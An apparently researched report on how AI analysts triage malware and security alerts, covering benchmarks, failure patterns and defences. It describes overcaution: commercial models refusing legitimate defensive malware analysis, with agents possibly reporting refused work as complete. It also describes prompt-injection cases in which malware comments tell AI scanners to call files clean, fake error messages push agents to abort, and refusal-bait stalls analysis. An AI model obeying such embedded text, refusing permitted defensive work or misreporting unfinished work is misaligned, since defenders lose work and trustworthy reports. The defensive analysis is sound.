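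Nobody has found a method of first selection that makes a large difference, although improving this step would seem to be the remedy. With the rest of the system unchanged, it missed 11 of 100 pieces of malware when using the scoring formula, 18 when choosing the longest functions, and 13 when choosing at random, though the random selection was the luckiest of five attempts. Raising the limit on the first selection from 75 functions to 100 caught two more pieces of malware and produced two more false alarms.

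Code was still much more useful than metadata, such as a program's headers and list of imports. When the same small model was given only metadata, it flagged just one of 100 pieces of malware and labelled 145 of the 200 files suspicious. With only code, it caught 90% of the malware but raised 56 false alarms. Adding the metadata to the code cut the false alarms to 30 with almost no loss of recall. A system meant to clear harmless files therefore needs both code and metadata.

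### Why compiled code is harder than source code

Language models are very good at writing and correcting software but have difficulty with malware. Raff, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2026) explain why the two tasks are so different in *Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure*. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and several of them work for CrowdStrike, which sells malware detection. Most of their reasons are technical and easy to check.

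A coding assistant starts with source code, which programmers write for other people to read. Compiling turns source code into machine code and usually discards the comments and most of the names, so a decompiler has to reconstruct what it can. Before that, a tool must separate instructions from data, which is also uncertain. Programs store the two side by side, and instructions vary in length, so a tool that misreads one byte may misread what follows. Malware authors add to the difficulty by exploiting differences between the published file format and what Windows will run.

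File size is another obstacle. In the standard design, the models behind chatbots compare every token (a word or fragment of a word) in their input with every other, so doubling the input quadruples the memory this takes. A large program is far too long to process this way, and cutting it short may remove the malicious part. Attackers sometimes pad their malware because large files are hard to analyse.

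The order of the code is also misleading. In ordinary prose, related sentences tend to be near each other, and language models seem to rely on this even when they can accept very long inputs. But a program jumps between parts of the file as it runs, so the next instruction to run may be far away, and neighbouring instructions may never run in sequence.

A verdict on a suspicious file is also much harder to check than code. A coding assistant can run its program against a set of tests and try again if one fails, but no comparable test exists for whether a program is malicious. An experienced analyst may need hours to weeks to examine one file in detail, and experts sometimes disagree about the result. This makes it expensive both to train a model on the task and to grade it. Malware authors also have a strong incentive to hide what their programs do, whereas nobody writes ordinary software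 to deceive a coding assistant.

Some of these arguments apply less to current AI analysts than to a model that reads a whole file byte by byte. Project Ire and TRIAGE-CPG use conventional tools to decompile the file and show the model one function at a time, so the file's raw size and scattered layout don't affect the model directly. But these systems then have to choose which functions to read, and the results on large files suggest that this is a serious drawback.

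Raff and colleagues still see some use for the technology. They cite a demonstration by the network company Cisco in which AI agents took 46 minutes to analyse one fairly simple piece of malware that had no serious defences. That is slow for a scanner but may cost less than an expert's time. They suggest giving simpler cases to AI and harder ones to people, which requires some way of telling in advance which cases are simple.

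### How far the test results can be trusted

The figures for TRIAGE-CPG rely on VirusTotal's antivirus engines to identify which files were malware. This is a reasonable way to label 1,000 files with little effort, but it means conventional antivirus had already caught every piece of malware in the test. The results therefore can't show whether a language model would catch malware that antivirus misses, which is the main reason a SOC would want one.

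The labels can also be wrong, particularly for new files. Sava and colleagues excluded disputed files, those with one to nine detections. Microsoft's backdoor variant had one detection in late May and seven a week later, so they would have excluded it on both dates. If they had collected it before any engine detected it, they would have labelled it harmless and counted a model's correct warning as a false alarm. Excluding disputed files avoids many of these labelling mistakes, but it probably also makes the models look better than they would in use.

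Microsoft's harder test has the opposite bias, since it contained only files that other automated tools had failed to classify. Comparing Ire's 26% recall with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 65% would be unfair to Ire, because the systems used models of different ages and the files differed greatly in difficulty. A SOC that sends its AI analyst only the files its scanners couldn't resolve can still expect results closer to Ire's on the hard files than to those from the TRIAGE-CPG test.

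The even mix of malware and harmless files also makes a flag look more reliable than it would be in practice. The test left out programs built with Microsoft's .NET framework and any from which the decompiler could not recover a usable function.

Teams that run their own trials may overestimate a system's accuracy if they measure it on the files they used for tuning. The researchers chose their settings using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 on the tuning files but only 0.727 on the final 600. Some of the drop may be chance, but systems commonly do better on the files their designers used to adjust them.

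### Are the written reports accurate?

A person who receives an escalated file will probably start with the AI's written explanation. Sava and colleagues compared the models' reports on malware with VirusTotal's information about the same files. Depending on the model, the reports agreed with VirusTotal on what the program could do in 75–96% of cases, on its role in an attack in 66–83%, and on the type of malware in 56–76%. They named the right malware family in only 1–6% of cases. The low figure for families is not very damaging, because security companies use different names for the same family and the code rarely contains those names.

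About half of the reports on malware understated what it could do, and 13–22% overstated it. More worryingly, an average of 35% of the reports on harmless files overstated what the program did. An analyst reading such a report would see a confident account of dangerous behaviour in an innocent program.

These percentages are rough because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the eight language models under test, did the comparing. They also measure agreement with VirusTotal, which may be incomplete. The study did not test whether the reports helped human analysts make better decisions.

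### Reading sandbox reports

Running the file in a sandbox avoids some of the problems with packed code, but the AI then has to interpret the sandbox's output. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this. Researchers from Meta and CrowdStrike ran real malware in a sandbox and gave the models the resulting reports, along with 609 multiple-choice questions about them. The malware included ransomware, password stealers, remote-access tools and programs that disable security software. A language model drafted the questions, and security experts checked and edited each one.

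The models answered between 23% and 34% of the questions correctly, while random guessing would score between about 0.6% and 4%, depending on the guessing strategy. The models' scores are low, but the marking was strict. A question could have several right answers, and a model had to choose all of them and nothing else. A model that found three of four malicious behaviours would get no credit, though its answer might be quite useful to an analyst.

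Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did not improve on other models as much as they do in mathematics and programming. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers had not trained them on this kind of security work. Many of the reports approached or exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that several of the models could accept, but cutting them down to the essential fields made no significant difference to the scores, so length was apparently not the main difficulty. Length does rule out some smaller models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) skipped this part of the benchmark because its models had trained on inputs of at most 8,000 tokens.

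CyberSOCEval also tests comprehension rather than triage. Every report came from malware, so the test doesn't measure how well models distinguish malicious files from harmless ones. The scores also predate the release of GPT-5 and Claude 4. The researchers corrected the malware results in October 2025, after a team at Microsoft found a bug in the scoring code.

### Newer models

Two results from the second half of 2026 suggest that the newest models are much better at reverse engineering but still unreliable on realistic programs.

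*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Its programs are meant to match real software in size and protections against analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%, although both are strong at security work when they have the source code. Compiler settings made relatively little difference to the agents, but realistic size mattered, which fits the poor results on large files in the TRIAGE-CPG test.

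*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of several programs, including a backdoor that other researchers attribute to the Turla hacking group. The model GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, with help from Kimi K3. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, and when the researchers compiled it, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions. This is far more of a program than a model needs to recover to reach a triage verdict.

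But the backdoor was small, and the researchers already knew it was malware. The tool's 92.8% similarity score measures how alike the two versions are in structure, so Intezer had to check their behaviour separately. It did not publish the time or cost of the work, which both matter to a team with hundreds of files in its queue. Neither Intezer nor the SRE-Bench researchers asked the models to tell malware from harmless software, so their results don't provide a newer miss rate to compare with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 23%. Malware authors have also been encrypting and obfuscating their programs for years, which Intezer says makes programs harder for AI agents to rebuild.

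## How reliably does AI investigate the alerts around a file?

AI analysts have done well in some tests that gave them the right evidence, but they are much less reliable when they have to find it themselves. In the most detailed test of how well they search for evidence, five common designs wrongly dismissed between 40% and 70% of the alerts that belonged to an attack. A redesigned system dismissed only 3%, but in a narrow test that its own designers ran.

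### Why one log is rarely enough

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show how little a single log can prove. A web server's application log records a request that tries to make the server print its list of user accounts, followed by a status code that means "success". The entry shows only that a suspicious request arrived and that the server answered. The server's audit log can show whether the command ran, and a recording of the network traffic can show whether the attacker received anything.

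Logs are just as necessary for investigating a suspicious file, because its code can't show whether anyone ran it. But some relevant facts aren't in the logs. Tsegai and colleagues point out that to decide whether an event was expected, an analyst may need to know an employee's role or whether the IT department had approved maintenance for that night.

### How an agent searches a SIEM

ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built from a simulated attack, tests whether AI agents can find this evidence. They replayed four days of logs in order into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and its rules raised alerts about both the attack and ordinary activity.

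The agent starts with one alert and nothing else. It can list other alerts by rule, machine and time, or search the logs for a user name or IP address. It can also count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine an identifier belongs to. After each search it reads the result and decides whether to search again. Finally it clears or escalates the alert and writes a justification. (ALERT-BENCH has no separate verdict for flagging.)

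The test used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. An attacker's search for hidden directories on a web server produced 126 of these, and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, produced 94. Three came from a scan for network services and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights. Most of the harmless alerts were about successful logins to a mail server or routine network events.

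### Five designs, all with many misses

The researchers compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. Each used the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. The published rates work out to these counts:

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts cleared (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40%) | 1 |
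| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of the last result | 116 (52%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, after which the model criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, after which the model writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70%) | 69 |

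Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, missed the fewest attacks and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 and did worst.

Most of the misses were avoidable with the tools available. At least one of the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. A SOC could cut the misses to 12% of attack alerts by running all five methods and escalating an alert whenever any of them did, but it would also escalate 143 harmless alerts and pay for five investigations of every alert.

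### What went wrong in the investigations

Tsegai and colleagues recorded every search in all 6,235 investigations, so they could look for patterns behind the misses.

The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that an alert was harmless. When none of its searches found any records, ReAct cleared 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. But an empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. Across the five methods, agents cleared 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18%) were attacks. Attacks also made up 18% of the whole test set, so the lack of records was almost no evidence that an alert was safe to clear.

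This habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so an agent that clears any alert it can't find evidence about will usually be right. But the other 391 misses came after at least one search had found records, so the agents also misread evidence or stopped too early.

Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. Self-Refine mostly escalated harmless alerts it had correctly cleared, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed real attacks it had first identified, so the number it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 changes, Self-Refine had found no new records since its first verdict and was only reinterpreting what it had already read. A SOC that tells its model to "double-check your answer"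 may therefore be adding errors.

The agents also ran about as many searches before clearing an alert as before escalating one. Clearing should require a more thorough investigation, because a wrongly cleared alert is harder to notice than a wrongly escalated one. Yet in four of the five methods, the agents had found fewer records before clearing. ReAct averaged 0.9 successful searches before clearing an alert and 1.2 before escalating one. The agents' tendency to clear alerts when their searches found nothing probably explains part of this gap.

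### How AIDA works

Tsegai and colleagues designed a new system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to correct these failures. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one conventional program:

1. The "Strategist" decides what to search for, with up to five searches in a round. The conventional program, called the "Executor", runs each search and adds the result to a shared record. Nothing in this record can be changed or deleted later, and it distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
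2. The Strategist commits to a provisional verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it must commit on the basis of what it has.
3. The "Adversary" receives the alert, the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It checks that the cited facts are really in the record. It objects if the evidence contradicts the verdict or if something important is missing.
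4. The "Judge" weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. To clear an alert, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case. If neither standard is met, it can order another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

In one investigation, an employee's mail account had seven successful logins within three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert as an attack, with 95% confidence, on the grounds that the logins were too fast for a person. The Adversary objected that there had been no failed logins and no connection from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge accepted the objection and correctly cleared the alert.

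AIDA cleared 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%, while Direct-Prompt cleared 91. AIDA escalated 230 alerts to people, or 18.4% of the total. A perfect system would have escalated almost as many, because attacks made up 18.0% of the test set. Only 12 of the alerts that AIDA escalated were harmless. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents.

### Where the improvement came from

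The debate between the roles reduced false alarms but caught none of the missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts and was right every time, but all 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Judge also never ordered a second round when GPT-4.1 was the model.

A smaller test on 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related, gave similar results. The Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts, as many as the full system, with less than a fifth of the tokens. It escalated five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system. A version with a Judge but no Adversary caught 52 attack alerts and escalated four harmless ones. These differences are too small to rank the versions reliably, but a SOC that mainly wants to avoid missing attacks might not need the full system.

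Most of the gain seems to come from better searching. With each of the five original methods, the agent ran at least one search that returned nothing in 97 or more of the 225 attack investigations. With AIDA, which used the same tools, this happened in only ten. Those ten included four of AIDA's seven misses, so a miss was still more likely when a search returned nothing.

The Strategist's instructions are a likely reason. They describe clearing an alert as the higher-stakes decision and tell the model to try different search terms and time windows when it finds little. They also warn that, for scans, the alert itself may contain the only sign of an attack. The advice is sensible but suits this test unusually well, because 223 of the 225 attack alerts came from scanning. The researchers had also adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated attack. Their experiments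 don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the shared record, so another team can't tell which of the two to copy.

### How far the result is likely to carry over

The 3.1% miss rate mostly measures how well AIDA recognises two kinds of web scan, which set off two closely related rules. Only five attack alerts came from anything else, and AIDA missed four: all three from the service scan and one of the two about administrator rights. Five alerts are far too few to estimate an error rate. The main test therefore gives almost no evidence of how AIDA handles an intruder who has gained administrator rights, who is more dangerous than one scanning a website. Three of AIDA's misses may have been unavoidable, because an otherwise identical log line also appeared in harmless activity.

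AIDA also did well on a second simulated attack, which included password cracking, remote control of a server and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and escalated two of 317 harmless ones. This is encouraging because the researchers didn't readjust the instructions, but the logs came from the same collection as the first set, and 20 attack alerts leave a wide margin of error. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, and found nothing except the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge depended on the same incomplete evidence, so they accepted the Strategist's mistaken verdict instead of correcting it.

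Results also vary by model. On the 300-alert test, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 but escalated 31 harmless alerts.

Counting alerts can also make the five original methods look worse than they would be in practice. One scan can set off dozens of alerts, and an analyst who receives any of them may find the rest, so a system that clears 40% of a scan's alerts has not necessarily missed the scan.

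Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, avoids this problem by counting whole attacks. He simulated the logs of a large cloud provider, in which conventional detection software had already raised alerts for 39 attacks. Two Gemini models received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. They removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31–44%). The stronger model missed 9 attacks instead of 12 when it could investigate with tools, but it let through about nine false alarms a day instead of three. Limiting which alerts the weaker model could close reduced the number of attacks it missed from 17 to 11. This is one researcher's simulation, but it suggests that high miss rates are not just a result of counting alerts instead of attacks.

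Tsegai and colleagues present AIDA as support for analysts rather than a replacement, and recommend that a person review high-impact decisions. They did not test whether analysts work faster or make better decisions when they use its records.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

Several other tests supply the evidence along with the alert. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave agents 135 alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic, and 25 deeper investigations. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did significantly better than older models, especially on the more complex tasks, but the researchers still saw a lot of room for improvement. The five methods in ALERT-BENCH ran on GPT-4.1, which is older than both, so newer models might miss fewer attacks there too. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for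 Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, report that their own system graded an alert's risk with 94.2% accuracy. That system was also given the context, so a SOC can't expect the same accuracy from an agent that must find its own evidence.

Models can also be too suspicious when they read logs that someone else has selected. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logs from a large public dataset, cut into chunks of 400 lines. All five models recognised all five attacks in the triage test. But GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini flagged 12 of 145 harmless chunks (8%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116 (80%). The harmless chunks covered less than seven minutes of activity on individual machines, so even the 8% rate could produce a very large number of false alarms if a SOC used the models to read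 logs continuously. The models reacted strongly to unusual names and bursts of activity, both of which are common in legitimate software.

This is the opposite of the error in ALERT-BENCH, possibly because a long log nearly always contains something odd, whereas an agent that searches badly sees nothing odd. The tests also used different instructions and models. In a second set of logs, GPT-5 mini caught only two of five attacks, so a team can't assume that a model will be cautious because it was cautious in one test.

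Recognising an attack is also easier than understanding it. Wang and colleagues gave eight models 216 sets of evidence, already assembled from three kinds of log, and asked whether each attack had reached preparation, execution or a visible result, or whether there was not enough evidence to tell. The best model was right 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. How far an attack got matters after triage, because a team responds differently to a failed attempt than to a theft of data.

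### When the agent has no alert to start from

Finding an attack without any alert is harder still. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave agents a database of raw Windows logs from 106 attack procedures and asked them to find the exact times of the malicious events without hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified an average of 3.8% of the events. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives the same model an average score of 46%, apparently on a different measure, against a pass mark of 50%. Both sources report that no model passed.

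This task is closer to tier-3 threat hunting than to triage, so the scores don't predict how often an agent will wrongly clear an alert. The researchers' company, Simbian, sells AI for SOCs and argues that language models need additional software of the kind it provides.

Agents do better with a specific question to answer. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) contains 7,542 questions about attacks on a Microsoft cloud environment, which agents answer by searching 57 tables of logs. Each question includes some background from the investigation, and the best model scored 0.606 out of 1. That score is well short of reliable, though a wrong answer to one question may not lead to a wrong verdict.

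### The lack of independent field trials

Nobody appears to have published an independent trial that measures how many real attacks an AI analyst wrongly dismisses in a working SOC. Simbian says its product is 95% accurate in production, according to SecurityBrief US. That figure is the vendor's own, and accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare, because if 1% of alerts are attacks, a system that dismisses every alert is 99% accurate.

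The published prototypes don't establish how reliably AI investigates alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a group of agents that search SIEM logs and other sources. It draws on records of how analysts handled alerts in production environments, which are more realistic than simulated data, but its designers evaluated it themselves. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) reports a clear improvement over a basic system, but only on simple attacks such as repeated password guessing. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect precision and recall for a triage agent, but the test used only six invented alerts.

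A field trial would be difficult to run because a working SOC has no complete record of which alerts came from real attacks. Analysts would have to re-examine a large sample of the alerts the AI had cleared, including many that look ordinary, and they could still overlook the attacks it missed. In a simulated attack, researchers know which alerts the attack caused, but a simulation can't reproduce everything that employees, administrators and software normally do in a particular company.

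## Can malware mislead the AI that reads it?

Malware can mislead the AI that reads it, at least in tests. Since 2025, some malware authors have put text in their files for AI analysts to read, and researchers have shown that such text can change a model's verdict. Nobody appears to have published a confirmed case of such text getting malware past an AI system that an organisation was relying on. But an attacker also gains if the AI stops without reaching a verdict, and commercial models sometimes refuse security work even when no attacker has tried to make them.

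### Why a model can confuse evidence with instructions

A language model reads its instructions and the file's contents as a single stream of text. When a SOC asks a model to judge the invoice converter, the stream contains the SOC's question and whatever its tools extracted from the program, such as decompiled code, names and stored messages. If the program contains a sentence that resembles an instruction, the model may follow it. The security company ESET says today's models have no reliable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in the data that a model reads, to change what the model does or concludes.

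Malware triage is especially exposed to misleading text because the attacker wrote the data that the AI reads. The attacker chooses a program's stored messages, its function names and the company name it displays, and can also add comments to a script. The computer ignores comments when it runs the script, so a message to an AI need not change what the malware does. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026), of Cisco's threat-research group Talos, distinguishes such messages from packing and similar tricks, which obstruct the analysis of the code itself. The embedded text takes effect later, when a tool passes what it has extracted to a language model.

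An attacker might want the model to give a false verdict that clears the malware, or to abandon the analysis by refusing, stopping early or running out of room before it reaches the malicious code. An attacker might also try to misuse the agent's tools. ESET warns that if an agent can call an unpacker or similar program, attackers could in some cases hijack those calls to deliver or run malware. That risk is a reason to isolate the agent, but the cases below involve false verdicts and abandoned analyses.

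### The documented cases

Fetterman describes FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer, as the first malware of this kind. Google's threat researchers have reported its use in real attacks. Its author added a comment telling AI tools that the script was harmless and describing an innocent purpose that none of the code serves. In the 15 months after someone first submitted the script to VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), Talos traced one such evasion text to a red-team instructor. The copying shows that attackers think the text is worth including, but not that it works.

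In June 2025, Check Point, another security company, described a Windows prototype that someone had uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal. It seemed unfinished and displayed information about the computer that working malware would normally send to an attacker. Its author had included text intended to make an AI declare the file harmless. Check Point's *AI Evasion* reports that the company's own AI analysis system flagged the file as malicious and identified the attempted prompt injection. The technical report, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), states that the attack failed against some models and that one can only speculate about the prototype author's motives.

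The next cases came from working attacks. In March 2026 Cloudflare, which runs customers' scripts on its network, found some containing text meant to mislead its AI detection. Attackers have also put such text into open-source packages that programmers download. ESET describes one campaign in which they told any model reading the package to ignore the malicious code and report the package as clean. In another package, the attacker tried to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once, before the model reached the malicious code.

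SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a more elaborate attempt. Gaslight is a backdoor for Macs that steals browser data and a copy of the file in which macOS stores passwords. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages, many reporting faults such as expired credentials, a lack of memory or a full disk. Its developers apparently intended the messages to make an AI agent treat its own session as failing and then abort, shorten or refuse the analysis.

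SentinelLABS does not report testing the messages on an AI analyst, and gives no example of the messages stopping a deployed product. VirusTotal's static engines still did not detect the file on 23 June, a month after it was uploaded, but that isn't evidence that the messages work, because a conventional engine that looks for known code has no session for them to cast doubt on.

*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Help Net Security, 31 August 2026) describes another attempt to stop an analysis, which ESET found in a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. The group had added a comment on a subject that commercial models refuse to discuss, hoping that an AI scanner would stop before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. It doesn't report that the comment stopped a scanner either. In other recent attacks,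 the group had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running on the victim's machine, so it seems to regard AI as one more tool to avoid.

These cases are still rare. Fetterman counts 84 samples from four malware families between January 2025 and July 2026. Talos finds them by searching for suspicious language, so it probably misses text that its searches don't cover.

### How often the text works

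According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Even at that rate, the attack can still be worthwhile because adding the text takes very little effort. It can also backfire, as it did when Check Point's model flagged the attempt, because text meant to influence the analysis makes a file look more suspicious.

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes a larger test. Its researchers added deceptive notes to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and sent them to seven models in 18,400 requests. The effect depended heavily on the model. The most vulnerable model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. File size reduced detection more than the notes did. The models detected only 12–18% of the largest scripts, with or without the notes. The test by Sava and colleagues also found poor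 results on large programs. A team worried about evasion should check how its AI analyst handles large files before it spends much time on prompt injection.

In a laboratory test reported in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), altered files led an older model to change 30 of its 35 correct verdicts to benign. Newer models mostly lowered their severity or confidence instead. A hardened prompt helped only partly.

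None of these results shows how often such attacks would succeed against real SOCs, which may use different models, instructions and supporting tools. The lack of confirmed successes in real attacks is only mildly reassuring, because if deceptive text led an AI analyst to clear a file, probably nobody would read the text. Researchers publish the attempts they catch, so their reports would tend to leave out the successful ones.

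### Defences and their limits

Fetterman and SentinelLABS advise treating everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The triage system can mark where the file's contents begin and end, and tell the model to report any instructions it finds there instead of obeying them. This takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the model reads the markers and the warning in the same input as the sample, and Gaslight imitates the formatting that a triage system might use for its own messages. Better instructions therefore reduce the risk but can't guarantee that a model will distinguish the sample's text from the system's instructions.

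A more dependable precaution is to keep hostile text away from the model, and SentinelLABS tells builders of triage tools to be prepared to do this. For example, a conventional program could remove the comments from a script before the model reads it. The script would behave the same way, and the messages in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker would never reach the model. The program should keep the original text for human analysts, because an attempt to deceive the AI is useful evidence.

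Removing text that an attacker could have written is harder with compiled programs, because their stored text may include evidence the model needs, such as the address of an attacker's server or a ransom note. File metadata also helped to reduce false alarms in the test by Sava and colleagues, but Choi and colleagues point out that malware authors partly control it. Removing everything an attacker could have written would therefore also remove much of the evidence that helps the model recognise harmless files.

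Some deceptive text contains no instructions. Gaslight has a label that makes it look like an Apple system service, a common tactic in Mac malware. A filter that looks for commands to an AI would not stop a false name. Choi and colleagues therefore call for checks that separate verified facts from claims the attacker controls.

Suppose the invoice converter names a well-known software company as its publisher. That name is only a claim until a conventional tool confirms that the company's digital signature is valid. A description of the program as a simple document converter is also a claim, which the analyst can compare with the program's behaviour in a sandbox. The AI can use such claims to decide what to check, but should not count them as reasons to clear the file.

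Verification can also fail. A valid signature identifies who signed a program but doesn't prove that the program is harmless, and some malware does nothing in a sandbox. A second check on the AI's report, like Project Ire's validator, could still pass a misleading report if the recorded evidence merely repeats the file's description of itself.

Teams can also search for the manipulative text itself, though this will catch crude attempts better than subtle ones. Fetterman argues that such text is always detectable because it has to be plain text for a model to read it. This is right in principle, but a scanner still has to recognise an unfamiliar message, possibly in another language, and a false product description can look like a genuine one.

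A file that appears to address an AI analyst should go to a person or to deeper analysis, even if the model has judged it harmless. It should not be flagged as malicious automatically, because legitimate programs that use language models also contain instructions to those models. Escalation takes time, and ESET warns that attackers could exploit the delay by steering agents towards steps that need human approval. A team may spend an hour on a file because its author added one sentence, but that is better than letting the sentence influence the decision to clear it.

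### When the provider's safeguards refuse

GuardBreaker was meant to provoke a refusal, but AI models sometimes refuse defenders' requests anyway. AI companies train their models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, and may also block requests that look dangerous. A defender asking what a piece of malware does may use the same words as an attacker who wants to write malware.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate defensive requests, using 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those for malware analysis, but none of those for log analysis. These figures count evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals.

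The models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the authorisation statements from the first of these groups, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. One possible reason is that attackers often make the same claim and the models have learned to associate it with misuse.

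The three models in the study date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. A more recent incident suggests that the problem persists. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack, which involved more than 17,000 recorded actions, according to SC Media. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required sending real attack commands to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests. According to Fortune (2026), the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

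Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys it contained, inside the company. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) says that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face still finished the analysis in hours, and it says such work would usually take days, so using AI helped despite the refusals. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and equipment to change models during an incident, and most organisations would find that much harder.

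Bianco, who also works for Talos, argues that a SOC should decide for itself what its AI may do. He recommends monitoring how often models refuse and either keeping a fallback model ready or using one that doesn't refuse. In a later newsletter, *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, Bianco (2026) adds that a team should be able to lift particular safeguards temporarily when it has authorisation. Providers can reasonably object that they can't easily tell a defender from an attacker who claims to be one, and that loosening the safeguards for everyone would help both.

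A fallback model avoids that dispute, but the team has to test it separately because switching models could suddenly change the SOC's error rates. A model that refuses less often isn't necessarily harder to mislead. Using more computation may not solve the problem. When Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work, higher settings sometimes produced weaker or blocked responses.

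### No verdict must never count as a clear

A refusal becomes dangerous when the software around the model mishandles it. A person who sees a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent working alone may fail silently and report the task as complete. If the system closes every file that the AI did not flag, a refusal has the same effect as a "benign" verdict, and GuardBreaker would succeed without changing how the model classifies the file.

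ESET recommends that a lack of output should trigger further checks. The safest way to apply this is to let the software close a case only when it receives an explicit clear from a completed analysis. A SOC could build the rule into its system as follows:

1. A conventional program checks that the model's reply contains a verdict in the expected form. A refusal, an error message, an empty reply or a time-out fails this check.
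2. The program compares what the model received with what the tools extracted. If part of the material is missing because the file was too long or the tools could not read it, a "benign" verdict doesn't close the case.
3. If the check fails, the system records the reason and may try an approved fallback model once.
4. If there is still no complete verdict, the system escalates the file and keeps the case open.

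In the second step, the program should look only for material that went missing unexpectedly, such as the end of a script that was cut off. Systems such as TRIAGE-CPG deliberately show the model only a selection of a file's functions, so if the program counted every omission, it would escalate almost every large file.

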